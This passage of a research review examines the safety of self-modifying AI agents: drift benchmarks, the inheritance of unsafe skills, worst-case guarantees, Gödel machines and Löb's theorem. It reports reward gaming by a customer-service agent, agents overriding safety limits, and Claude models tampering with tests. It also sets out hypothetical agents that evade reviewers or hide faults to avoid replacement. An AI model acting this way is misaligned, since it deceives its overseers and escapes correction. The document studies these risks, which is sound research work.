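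Across three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while their twins failed none. The self-modifying agents also completed more tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

The zero is largely a result of how the experimenters chose the tests. They started with tests that the unmodified agent passed safely, then rewrote each one up to five times in search of a version that only the modified agent would fail. Across every version they tried, the modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and their unmodified twins failed 833 (24.3%). Only the modified agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the twin failed in 242. The difference, an increase of about 8 percentage points in the failure rate, is better evidence than the 514 alone, because two identical agents would also sometimes disagree by chance. Even this increase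 is probably too high for ordinary use, because the experimenters were searching for tests that modified agents would fail.

The comparison with the twins links the failures to self-modification as a whole, but not to any particular change. Das and colleagues acknowledge that linking them to a particular change would require a twin that differs from the modified agent in only one instruction, memory or tool.

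Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ruled out another explanation, prompt length. Their agents did only harmless tasks and wrote notes on what they had learned. For each new task, the agent added the three most relevant notes to its prompt. Because a longer prompt can by itself affect a model's behaviour, the experimenters also replaced the notes with wordier instructions of the same average length. The table gives the share of harmful web-browsing requests that each agent carried out.

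| Model | Without notes | With notes | Longer prompt, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The notes raised this share by 5 to 16 percentage points, while the longer prompt raised it by at most 3. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the notes, even though they came entirely from harmless work.

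### Harm that outlasts its source

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of inheritance. In one of its examples, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard set-up. Much later, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent recreates the leak.

The benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks in each sequence alternate between blocks of three malicious tasks and blocks of three harmless ones, and the agent updates its skill library after each block. The experimenters then delete everything except the library and give the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. If the agent does harm that an agent without such a library would not have done, that harm must come from the saved skills.

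Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agents and six methods of updating skills, all running on the same language model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 looked them up in a new session, and 15 did harm there (14 by a second judge model's count). When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose agents became less safe after purely harmless work. They tested their agents on harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used harmless requests in the final session. Together, the two studies suggest that harmless experience makes agents more willing to do harm when someone asks for it, but seldom leads them to do harm unasked. Agents that did harm unasked had usually learned from malicious tasks first.

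Mao and colleagues designed a safeguard that removes unsafe steps when the agent saves a skill and retires skills that later cause harm. In tests on one agent, it cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a second version, which keeps a repaired skill only if the skill still works on harmless tasks, the agent did harm in 5.3% of cases and completed 52.0% of its tasks.

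### Changed values, weaker refusals or lost ability

An agent may start to carry out harmful requests without having acquired new goals. In the memory experiments, the model's weights stay the same, so an operator can restore the original agent by deleting the notes.

To find out why the notes made agents less safe, Zhao and colleagues had people read cases in which an agent behaved safely without notes and unsafely with them. Most of the notes described how to finish tasks, and none covered when to refuse them. An agent with a note about finding and switching on the important objects in a room followed an instruction to light a candle and put it in a cupboard. Notes from tasks that the agent had refused made it safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

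Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in ability. In 39% of the cases for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on household tasks, the notes mainly helped it format its plan correctly. Without them, it would have failed at the harmful task for a technical reason, and the benchmark would have counted that failure as safe.

A customer-service agent studied by Shao and colleagues comes closer to a change of goals. It dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and recorded its actions and their ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings, against the company's interests. The agent may have acquired a new goal, or it may have pursued good ratings all along and only then learned how to get them.

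Das and colleagues also had a language model annotate the written reasoning in 480 traces from Kimi K2.5, without seeing the final answers. Self-modifying agents overrode a safety limit in 39.2% of traces, compared with 20.8% for their twins, which suggests that the self-modifying agents gave safety less weight. But they also noticed fewer problems, identifying unsupported claims in 11.2% of traces, compared with 24.6% for their twins. A monitor that read the traces caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harmful outputs from agents that had rewritten their tools, because a faulty tool can do harm even when the reasoning around it looks harmless.

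In other experiments, "alignment" means something more like good working habits. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to use a coding tool on difficult maths problems, then gave them easy problems that they could solve more efficiently without it. After five easy problems, one model's use of the tool on difficult problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The experiment did not test whether the model would do anything harmful.

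### The Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a direct measure of drift. Their Goal Drift Index compares an AI system's current answer with its first answer to the same problem:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{format}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}$$

- Δ_meaning is the distance between the two answers' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions.
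- Δ_words measures the change in how often each word occurs.
- Δ_format measures changes in features such as length, number of lines and use of lists.
- Δ_distribution is the distance between the embeddings of recent answers as a group and those of the original ones.

The weights and the alarm threshold of 0.44 come from a small set of calibration tasks on which people had labelled the drift. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeatedly revised its answers to 189 problems in response to feedback, for up to 20 cycles. A run was supposed to stop if the index passed the threshold, if the answer broke all its explicit constraints (for example, that code must be valid or that facts must not be invented), or if the system seemed likely to undo its earlier gains. It could also stop once the answers stopped improving.

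| Type of task | Quality before | Quality after | Average index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were invented facts. This is evidence that repeated revision can make answers more polished without making them much more truthful. But the index doesn't measure goals. It rises when the system corrects a wrong first answer, and it stays at zero if a system acquires a new goal but still answers maths problems in the same way. Even a complete reversal of meaning adds only 0.38 through the first term, too little to set off the alarm by itself. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index may also miss a system that was misaligned from the start.

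The experiment also doesn't show how much the safeguards helped, because it didn't include a system without them. Sahoo and colleagues argue that such a system would probably drift more. They also give two conflicting figures for the share of tasks on which the answers settled, 27.5% and 91.5%. The experiment changed the prompt and the answer, not the model's weights, so it provides little evidence about systems that retrain themselves or build successors.

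### The shape of the decline

Self-training produced the steadiest decline in safety. Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero on two models for 200 training steps and tested the models' safety every ten steps. They describe the decline as gradual and cumulative, which is consistent with a roughly straight line. However, their published curves are smoothed, and the decline may level off or steepen after 200 steps.

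The safety of their customer-service agent instead remained stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. This was a single scenario with only ten test questions, so it shows that a sudden collapse can happen but not how common such collapses are.

With memory built from harmless tasks, the decline in safety levels off. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models every 20 steps, and in each case the share of harmful requests carried out rose early and then stayed high. A likely reason is that the agent reads only three notes per task, so a larger library doesn't put more notes in the prompt. Agents behaved less safely when they could read seven or nine notes than when they could read one or three. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the share rose only from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues call this a continuing, compounding decline, but the rise is too small to show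 whether the decline is slow and steady or levelling off. It would also fit a logarithmic decline like the one Clymer and colleagues found in their simulation of drifting agents.

The first few malicious tasks also seem to cause most of the increase in harm. In two of the combinations that Mao and colleagues tested, the rate of harm in the new session was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. If each rate covers 150 final tasks (three in each of 25 sequences, for two combinations), harmful cases rose from 53 after three malicious tasks to 62 after nine, which could easily be chance. The starting rate of 16.0% is surprisingly high, given that the average for all 21 combinations was 1.5% when every task was harmless.

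The Goal Drift Index levelled off after three to five cycles. The stopping rule may explain part of this, because runs that drift past 0.44 are supposed to end and would no longer raise the average.

Han and colleagues argue that agents reach a tipping point after which feedback overrides their training. The table shows how often three of the researchers' models used the tool on difficult problems. DPO and GRPO are two methods of training a model to use the tool.

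| Easy problems seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |

In all three Qwen models, the steepest fall comes before the interval between the second and third easy problems, where they place it. The GRPO model loses about a fifth of its remaining tool use with each problem, so each drop is smaller than the last. A fourth model, GPT-4.1-mini, falls from about 59% to 48% after the first easy problem and then stays between 45% and 50%. Six measurements per model are too few to establish a tipping point.

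The same paper has a better candidate for a tipping point, in a game where eight agents decide whether to collude. Colluders benefit only if enough agents join in. Collusion spread from round to round when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. Theory predicts a tipping point in games like this, but the experiment ran for only three rounds. The result also shows that feedback can push agents back towards the behaviour their trainers wanted when misbehaviour doesn't benefit them.

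*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more alarming figure, a 40% loss of safety after 50 generations if each generation loses 1%. This figure is calculated (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), not measured. Because the losses compound, the decline slows with each generation. A constant loss of one percentage point per generation would total 50 points.

Most of the other results include no curve. The benchmark of Das and colleagues compares agents only after a handful of changes, and the coding agent with the sharp drop in refusals went through three rounds. Runs this short could not reveal any exponential growth. Suppose each update adds the same new error and amplifies the old ones by 5%. After five updates, the total is only about a tenth higher than if the errors simply added up, a difference too small to distinguish from the noise in these benchmarks. After 20 updates it is 65% higher,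 and after 100 it is 26 times as high.

An experiment that could detect such growth would therefore need at least dozens of updates. It would also need the controls that Gong and colleagues recommend: saved copies of intermediate versions, a matching agent that cannot modify itself, and an outside judge that stays the same. If the judge changed along with the agent, the score could fall because the judge had become stricter, or hold steady even though the agent had become worse.

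## Arguments for and against relying on worst-case guarantees

Experiments can only cover versions of an agent that already exist, in situations that someone has thought of. Some researchers argue that this will never be enough for a powerful agent that can modify itself, and that its builders need a guarantee covering every case. The argument has three premises:

1. A single failure of a powerful agent may do damage that nobody can undo.
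2. An optimiser may search for the cases in which things go wrong, so it doesn't help that these cases are rare.
3. Nobody can test later versions of the agent in advance under the conditions that matter.

According to the argument, if all three premises hold, only a bound on the loss in every case is good enough. Each premise is true in some settings and doubtful in others, and even together they don't quite require a bound that covers every case.

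### Failures that nobody can undo

Scientists can usually try again when an experiment fails, but in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people won't get unlimited retries with AI powerful enough to kill them.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks interviews about AI risk down into numbered premises, reconstructs his argument that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has managed with any complex software. But a safety guarantee only has to rule out catastrophes, and many bugs can't cause one. A mistake in a waterworks' billing program, for example, doesn't poison anyone. Ruling out catastrophes is a smaller task than eliminating every bug if the builders can stop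 most mistakes from turning into one.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) considers an AI system that makes 1,000 decisions per second and gets one in a billion wrong. It would make a mistake every 11.6 days on average, and the paper counts each mistake as a catastrophe. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much damage one decision can do.

In Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*, the need for worst-case guarantees depends on whether a situation is *low-stakes*, meaning that people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up, so developers don't have to foresee every rare failure.

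The formal version has three quantities. The stakes, ρ, are the most that one decision can cost if the system does what its makers want at every later step. The delay, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before it has learned from new data. T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose no more than a constant times

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

compared with an aligned system. Suppose that the constant is 1, a bad decision at the waterworks costs at most one hour of clean water, and the delay is ten decisions, one per hour. The permitted loss is then 1,000 hours out of the first 10,000, or 10%, but only 1% of the first million. If one decision could wreck the plant for good, ρ would be as large as the whole remaining future, and the limit would allow the town to lose everything.

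Standard training provably meets a limit of this kind only for *convex* problems, where it can't get stuck at a solution that is merely better than those near it. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, but his reasons are heuristic. The argument also depends on having a good measure of each decision's value.

In a *high-stakes* setting, a single decision can do damage that retraining can't repair, so good average performance isn't enough. Christiano splits the alignment problem roughly into the low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. He thinks the low-stakes part can also do harm, because if people can't understand what an AI system is doing, thousands of small changes can make their situation worse. A guarantee against single catastrophic decisions wouldn't prevent that.

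A self-modifying agent's choice of successor may or may not be high-stakes. If the engineers can restore the old version whenever they like, a bad successor means losing a few hours of clean water. If the successor can stop them from restoring it, the choice is high-stakes, even if the successor behaves perfectly for its first month. The builders therefore partly control whether the first premise holds.

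### Failures that something searches for

Quicksort, a common sorting method, is fast on most lists and very slow on a few. Programmers use it anyway because those few lists seldom come up. *The Alignment Trap* argues that they can't treat advanced AI the same way, because a powerful optimiser with the wrong goal will look for the rare cases and exploit them.

Suppose reviewers at the waterworks check every change that a successor proposes, and miss one harmful change in 10,000. If harmful changes arise by accident, the reviewers stop nearly all of them. But a successor that wanted to do harm, and could predict the reviewers' verdicts, might consider 50,000 harmful changes and submit only one that would pass. If the misses are independent, it has a 99.3% chance of finding a change they would miss. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark concludes that against a superintelligent adversary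 "trying is not enough", and that people should aim to make harm physically impossible.

This reasoning applies only when there is an adversary, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often assume one where there is none. A misaligned AI will look for ways past its developers' safeguards, so blocking some of its strategies achieves little if others remain. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters during training, does not look for ways past safeguards. Some of the models that training could produce may well be dangerous and still pass every test, but they can do harm only if training actually produces one, so the risk depends on how common they are. If half of the models that training might find are aligned, there is a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

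The same distinction applies to the chain of policies that reaches the exponential bound. An ε-optimiser tries, imperfectly, to maximise its original utility function, not to find a successor that fails at step 460. A successor that already has different goals might search for such failures, but the theorem doesn't assume that such a successor exists.

Some cases fall between random error and deliberate attack. Training favours outputs that the reward function overrates, and repeated retraining against the same tests favours faults that the tests miss. Neither process is aimed at catastrophe, but both can produce bad cases more often than chance would. The rarity of bad cases therefore gives some protection, though less than it would against purely random errors.

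### Versions that nobody can test in time

The third premise comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before an AI system can take over, its developers can observe failures and learn from them. Afterwards, in Yudkowsky's words, "failure kills the observer". *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* discusses the book's example, in which you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country. Making him mock dictator of your town first wouldn't tell you much, because Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. A real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament.

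The post's author replies that there will be many Bobs. One generation will do an intern's work, the next a junior employee's, and later ones may run a town and then a province. The disaster could come without warning only if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The author expects to see increasingly large failures along the way, although people might explain them away.

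Critics in the discussion answer that a capable AI wouldn't reveal itself early, because that would be an obviously bad strategy. Developers can improve their monitoring after every failure they catch, but they can only test the final version on an AI that is able to take over. Another commenter accepts that the conditions will be different but asks whether the differences will matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

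*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* tries to break the leap to more capable agents into small steps. Developers train agents they can trust with research tasks that would take a person 12 months. One such task is to build an agent they can trust with 24-month tasks, and so on. No system has to align one much more capable than itself, and the work that goes into oversight grows as the systems become more capable.

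A commenter objected that this assumes a solution at the start, since Anthropic's Claude models still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Developers can check automatically whether a model has tampered with the tests for its code, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed change will make a future AI more likely to follow instructions. The post's author replied that people only have to align the first system in the series, which needn't be much smarter than they are.

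In the terms of the exponential theorem, this proposal renews near-optimality at every handover, which would stop the loss from growing. But every overseer has to judge its successor correctly, and all of them may have inherited the same blind spot. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people could step in later. Judges already tend to defer to fairly simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, so human approval may mean little when a superhuman AI argues that its successor is safe. Conitzer writes that creating the AI that does the alignment research is "the last bit of alignment work we do" if people are no longer involved at all.

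How far the premise can be relied on depends largely on the speed of AI progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in 2019, the AI safety researcher guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without further efforts by people concerned about the long-term future. His main reason was that gradual progress would let researchers notice and correct failures. If AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he guessed a 70% chance of doom, perhaps more. He had little confidence in either figure, but the gap between them shows that his optimism depended heavily on researchers having time to test systems and correct failures.

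### From the premises to a bound over every case

Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that the probability of failure has to be zero. If an agent will choose 1,000 successors and its builders accept a 1% chance of catastrophe overall, a one in 100,000 chance of failure per handover is low enough, whether or not the failures are independent.

It is difficult to show that the chance is that low. To establish it by random testing with 95% confidence, the builders would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the future handovers, and under the third premise they cannot. Searching deliberately for failures is more efficient but also limited. Christiano gives the example of a system whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. With a thousand times as much computing power, the builders would find only about ten more failures,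 and many others may still occur in deployment.

The premises therefore rule out relying on tests alone, but they allow a high-probability guarantee if there is a reason to believe the probability besides a clean test record. Cryptographers design systems to withstand deliberate attacks, yet they generally accept a tiny chance that an attacker guesses the key. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper, describes the main alternatives to guarantees as inadequate, but the "high-assurance quantitative guarantees" it calls for need not mean certainty.

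The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems and more natural for dealing with an uncertain environment. But they may miss rare events, and engineers find it hard to combine them in a larger system that contains both AI and ordinary software. Against an adversary, a probability is meaningful only if it takes the adversary's search into account. The reviewers' miss rate of one in 10,000 did not, so it gave almost no protection even though it was accurate.

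### Planning for the worst without expecting it

Researchers can also study the worst case without predicting that it will happen. Shlegeris lists several reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as possible, and for each reason suggests a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| An adversary is choosing the case | The action is unusual, but something is selecting for actions like it |
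| Most of the available options are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so let's discuss how common the bad options are |
| The solution should be as general as possible | Perhaps, but a method that works here should also work in easier cases |
| Effort makes the most difference in bad scenarios | Agreed, and that is why they are worth working on |
| Many unlikely failures add up | This one probably won't happen, but it's worth ruling out with the others |

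Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with dividing these into reasons to *believe* that things will go badly and reasons to *work* on the possibility that they will. An adversary or a shortage of good options is a reason to believe things will go badly. The other three are reasons to work on the possibility, and someone can accept them and still be optimistic.

Cryptographers plan for the worst case because they want a general solution. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They didn't think this was usually true, but a method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening.

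The argument about effort can count for or against focusing on bad scenarios. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances. A small amount of progress then raises that chance about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. People who expect things to go well should therefore prepare for worse scenarios than they expect, while people who expect disaster should work on better ones.

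Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to join the team that labels an AI system's training data, but he thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If these were independent and each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%.

Christiano's reasons for seeking methods that work in the worst case are mostly about how to do research. He proposes a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. If he succeeds, he discards or repairs the method. Thinking of one such story is often quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice. He can use simple, extreme examples, because a method that is supposed to work everywhere has to work in those too. A method developed this way may also hold up even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like.

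In 2021 he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that survives this process, and he expected to learn something about the hard cases if the search failed. He did not expect a proof of safety. His "worst case" is the worst *plausible* story, and he discards stories that contradict themselves or known facts.

Christiano also limits what a guarantee would have to cover. He calls a failure malign when the agent is using its intelligence against people, as when an agent at a waterworks hides a fault from the engineers to avoid being replaced. If the agent closes the wrong valve because an unfamiliar reading confused it, the failure is benign. He is more hopeful about ruling out malign failures than about ruling out every mistake.

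### Loose bounds and unmet assumptions

A correct bound can still be useless. One such bound allows an agent with slightly wrong beliefs to lose nearly everything, and a better proof couldn't tighten it much because its assumptions are too weak to rule out large losses.

Builders can get a tighter bound by assuming more, but the guarantee then holds only if the real system meets more conditions. Guarantees "are only as good as the model" of the world behind them, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) puts it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, gives a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions. Yampolskiy says that it can never reach 100%. These claims are compatible because a proof can be certain while its assumptions remain open to doubt. One of Yampolskiy's examples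 is a self-modifying system that stores parts of its code elsewhere in its environment, where a proof about the original program no longer covers them.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues against guaranteed-safe AI that proving a system safe according to a model of the world and a safety specification only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, is also sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, and notes that engineers have understood the practical limits of verification for decades. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, treats these two as the most substantive published critiques. Defenders of formal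 guarantees argue that ordinary engineering works well because its attackers have so far been human, and that AI attackers will require a much higher standard.

A bound over all cases also requires a list of cases. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to write down the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Its suggestions ranged from repairing security holes to ensuring that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were imagining different outcomes. Some had in mind a stronger version of today's AI, others a system that acts on its own in the physical world, and others a system whose thinking people couldn't follow at all. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because people who can't agree on the possible cases can't bound the loss in all of them or assign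 believable probabilities to them.

Shah has argued that verification needs a precise statement of what people want from an AI system, which nobody knows how to write, and that querying human judgement often enough instead would be very expensive. In the interview with AI Impacts, he called it "basically impossible" to prove that an AI system is aligned or beneficial. He also doubted that advanced AI would divide neatly into a goal and a model of the world, as many formal arguments assume. AI systems have since become very good at mathematics, so finding a proof is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2019, but deciding what to prove is as hard as before. The Singapore Consensus concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave, though it expresses hope that further research will make this practical.

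### The price in lost improvements

An agent that rejects every successor avoids bad ones but never improves. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies this trade-off for a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed modification. If the gate is a classifier, which sorts modifications into safe and unsafe by their measurable features, then generally either the expected number of unsafe modifications it accepts grows without limit, or it ends up rejecting almost every good one. The paper proves this for cases where the permitted risk falls as a power of the number of modifications, fast enough for the total to stay finite. The proof doesn't cover risks that fall more slowly, but the paper finds that a classifier still allows far less improvement than a gate that verifies each change.

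A hypothetical example shows where the drawback comes from. Suppose a gate scores every modification, the scores of safe and unsafe modifications follow two bell curves of the same width, and the safe ones score two standard deviations higher on average.

| Unsafe modifications accepted | Safe modifications accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The strictest of these settings rejects more than 99% of the available improvements. A gate with less overlap between the two curves would reject fewer. This trade-off doesn't apply to a gate that can prove a modification safe, but such a gate can accept only the modifications for which it finds a proof.

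Even a gate that measured true performance without error would have limits. Moser and colleagues prove that no computable gate can reject every harmful change and accept every good one if the candidates can depend on the gate itself. For example, a candidate might compute the gate's verdict in advance, then perform badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject", so either verdict would be wrong. This result requires an unlimited variety of candidates. They also show that builders can recover guarantees by restricting the system to a bounded set of possibilities, though this narrows the range of improvements.

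### What a bound proves and what an example proves

Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues combines two results that support very different conclusions. One is an upper bound that covers every agent that meets the theorem's assumptions, whatever successors it chooses. Builders who could show that their agent meets these assumptions could rely on the bound without knowing anything else about the agent.

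The chain of policies is a single agent that meets the same assumptions and eventually loses everything, so no long-run guarantee follows from those assumptions alone. This doesn't show that most such agents fail, or that any agent people are likely to build would fail. Tětek and colleagues write that their results "do not imply that every such agent will actually perform this poorly". They want to find out whether guarantees are possible, which is closer to the cryptographer's reason for studying worst cases than to forecasting.

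A change of assumptions also affects the two results differently. If builders learn more about their agent, the upper bound still holds, but the chain example may no longer apply. It is ruled out if every policy in charge is near-optimal at the moment it acts, because the chain does not meet that condition. If a real agent breaks one of the assumptions, the upper bound may no longer apply to it, but the chain still shows that the remaining assumptions are too weak for a guarantee.

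*The Alignment Trap* reads too much into a negative result. One of its theorems states that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and is catastrophically unsafe on an untested input. This is true, and it means that passing the tests doesn't prove a policy is safe, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such an unsafe policy.

According to another of its theorems, robustly safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that randomly chosen parameters would almost surely not produce one. The proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe policies being thin, but a thin boundary can enclose a large region. A policy that is safe with some margin normally stays safe if its parameters change slightly, so the safe policies around it have nonzero volume. In the paper's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) met its safety threshold,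 whereas we would expect none if robustly safe policies had measure zero.

Using the chain of policies as a forecast would require evidence of how often real agents choose successors that fail late. The experiments on self-improving language models were too short to provide it, because a successor that failed only long after the run ended would have looked like a success.

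## What can be guaranteed about a self-modifying agent

The strongest guarantee proposed for a self-modifying agent is a proof, before each change, that the change is worth making. Weaker guarantees are easier to obtain but cover less. They replace part of the proof with a model of the world, a statistical test or an argument from several kinds of evidence.

### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that works as follows:

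1. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be any learning algorithm, and a proof searcher.
2. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, the ways its environment might respond, and its utility function, including the cost of computing time.
3. The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs. They can add only axioms and valid inferences, so no false step can get in.
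4. It looks for a proof that carrying out a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
5. When it finds one, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 shows that searching for one good rewrite at a time isn't short-sighted, even though an early rewrite might rule out a better one later. If the machine keeps its current program, the search continues, so the value of keeping it already includes every rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite that is provably better than keeping the current program is therefore also better than waiting. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better as judged by the old one, which is Omohundro's argument in the form of a rule.

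The guarantee depends on the axioms. If they misdescribe the hardware or the environment, the machine can make a harmful change even though its proof is valid. The machine also has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove to be one within its limits of time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much about such improvements either, but people adopt most software changes after testing them, without proof.

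The search is also extremely slow. It divides its time among the possible proof-writing programs, giving less to longer ones. If the right program consists of ten instructions chosen from a set of 100, it gets about one step in $10^{20}$. Schmidhuber proves that the search time has the best possible order of growth, but that result ignores constant factors such as this one.

A proof of higher utility doesn't protect against distant failures if the utility function discounts the future. Suppose the planner at the waterworks loses 0.01 points every hour and can hand over to the program that runs the plant perfectly until hour 918, then shuts the plant down for good. With γ = 0.99, the shutdown loses less utility, discounted to hour 1, than a single hourly error, so a Gödel machine could prove that the handover is an improvement. Handing over immediately even has higher utility than waiting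 an hour for a flawless program, because the planner would make another hourly error during the wait.

Schmidhuber's own example of a utility function is a plain sum of rewards over the machine's lifetime. With a lifetime of 10,000 hours, the planner would lose 100 points and the program 9,083, so the machine would reject the program. Proof makes the agent's choice exact, but the utility function determines whether a distant disaster counts.

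### Why an agent can't prove that its own proofs are reliable

A Gödel machine that is to build a successor with a similar proof searcher also needs some assurance that the successor's proofs will lead to good actions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, like tiles that repeat a pattern. Formalising this in the most straightforward way leads to a difficulty they call the *Löbian obstacle*.

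Let T be the formal system (the axioms and rules of inference) in which the agent writes its proofs. The notation □φ means that T contains a proof of φ.

1. The agent approves a successor only if it can prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. The successor also uses T, and it opens a valve only if it has found a proof that doing so is safe. The agent can verify this by reading the successor's code.
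3. The agent therefore knows that if the successor opens the valve, then □(opening the valve is safe).
4. To conclude that opening the valve *is* safe, the agent needs to know that what T proves is true, at least in this case: □φ → φ.
5. According to Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ.

So the agent has to prove for itself, in advance, that each of the successor's possible actions is safe. That defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out things its predecessor couldn't.

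Löb's theorem is surprising because □φ → φ looks like a harmless statement of confidence. The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T contains a proof of this sentence, then φ." In symbols, L is equivalent to □L → φ. Suppose T can prove □φ → φ.

- If T contains a proof of L, it also contains a proof of □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe. Combining the two gives a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ.
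- Together with the supposition, this gives □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. So T has proved L.
- T can then also prove □L, and from L and □L it follows that φ.

The argument works for any φ, including "0 = 1". A system that declared all its own proofs reliable could prove anything, so its proofs would be worthless. Limits on memory and running time don't remove the difficulty, because a version of the theorem holds for agents that can write only proofs of limited length.

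The successor may still be safe despite this obstacle. Engineers or agents that accept stronger axioms than T can prove that T is reliable. But if every agent may trust only systems weaker than its own, each successor must use weaker axioms than its predecessor. An agent that starts with 1,000 layers of such axioms can approve a chain of 1,000 successors, and the last one can't approve another.

An agent could instead settle for proving that its successor will follow the same rule and act only on proofs in T. Such a proof would show that the successor obeys the rule, but not that obeying it has good results. This approach would also stop later versions from improving their logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

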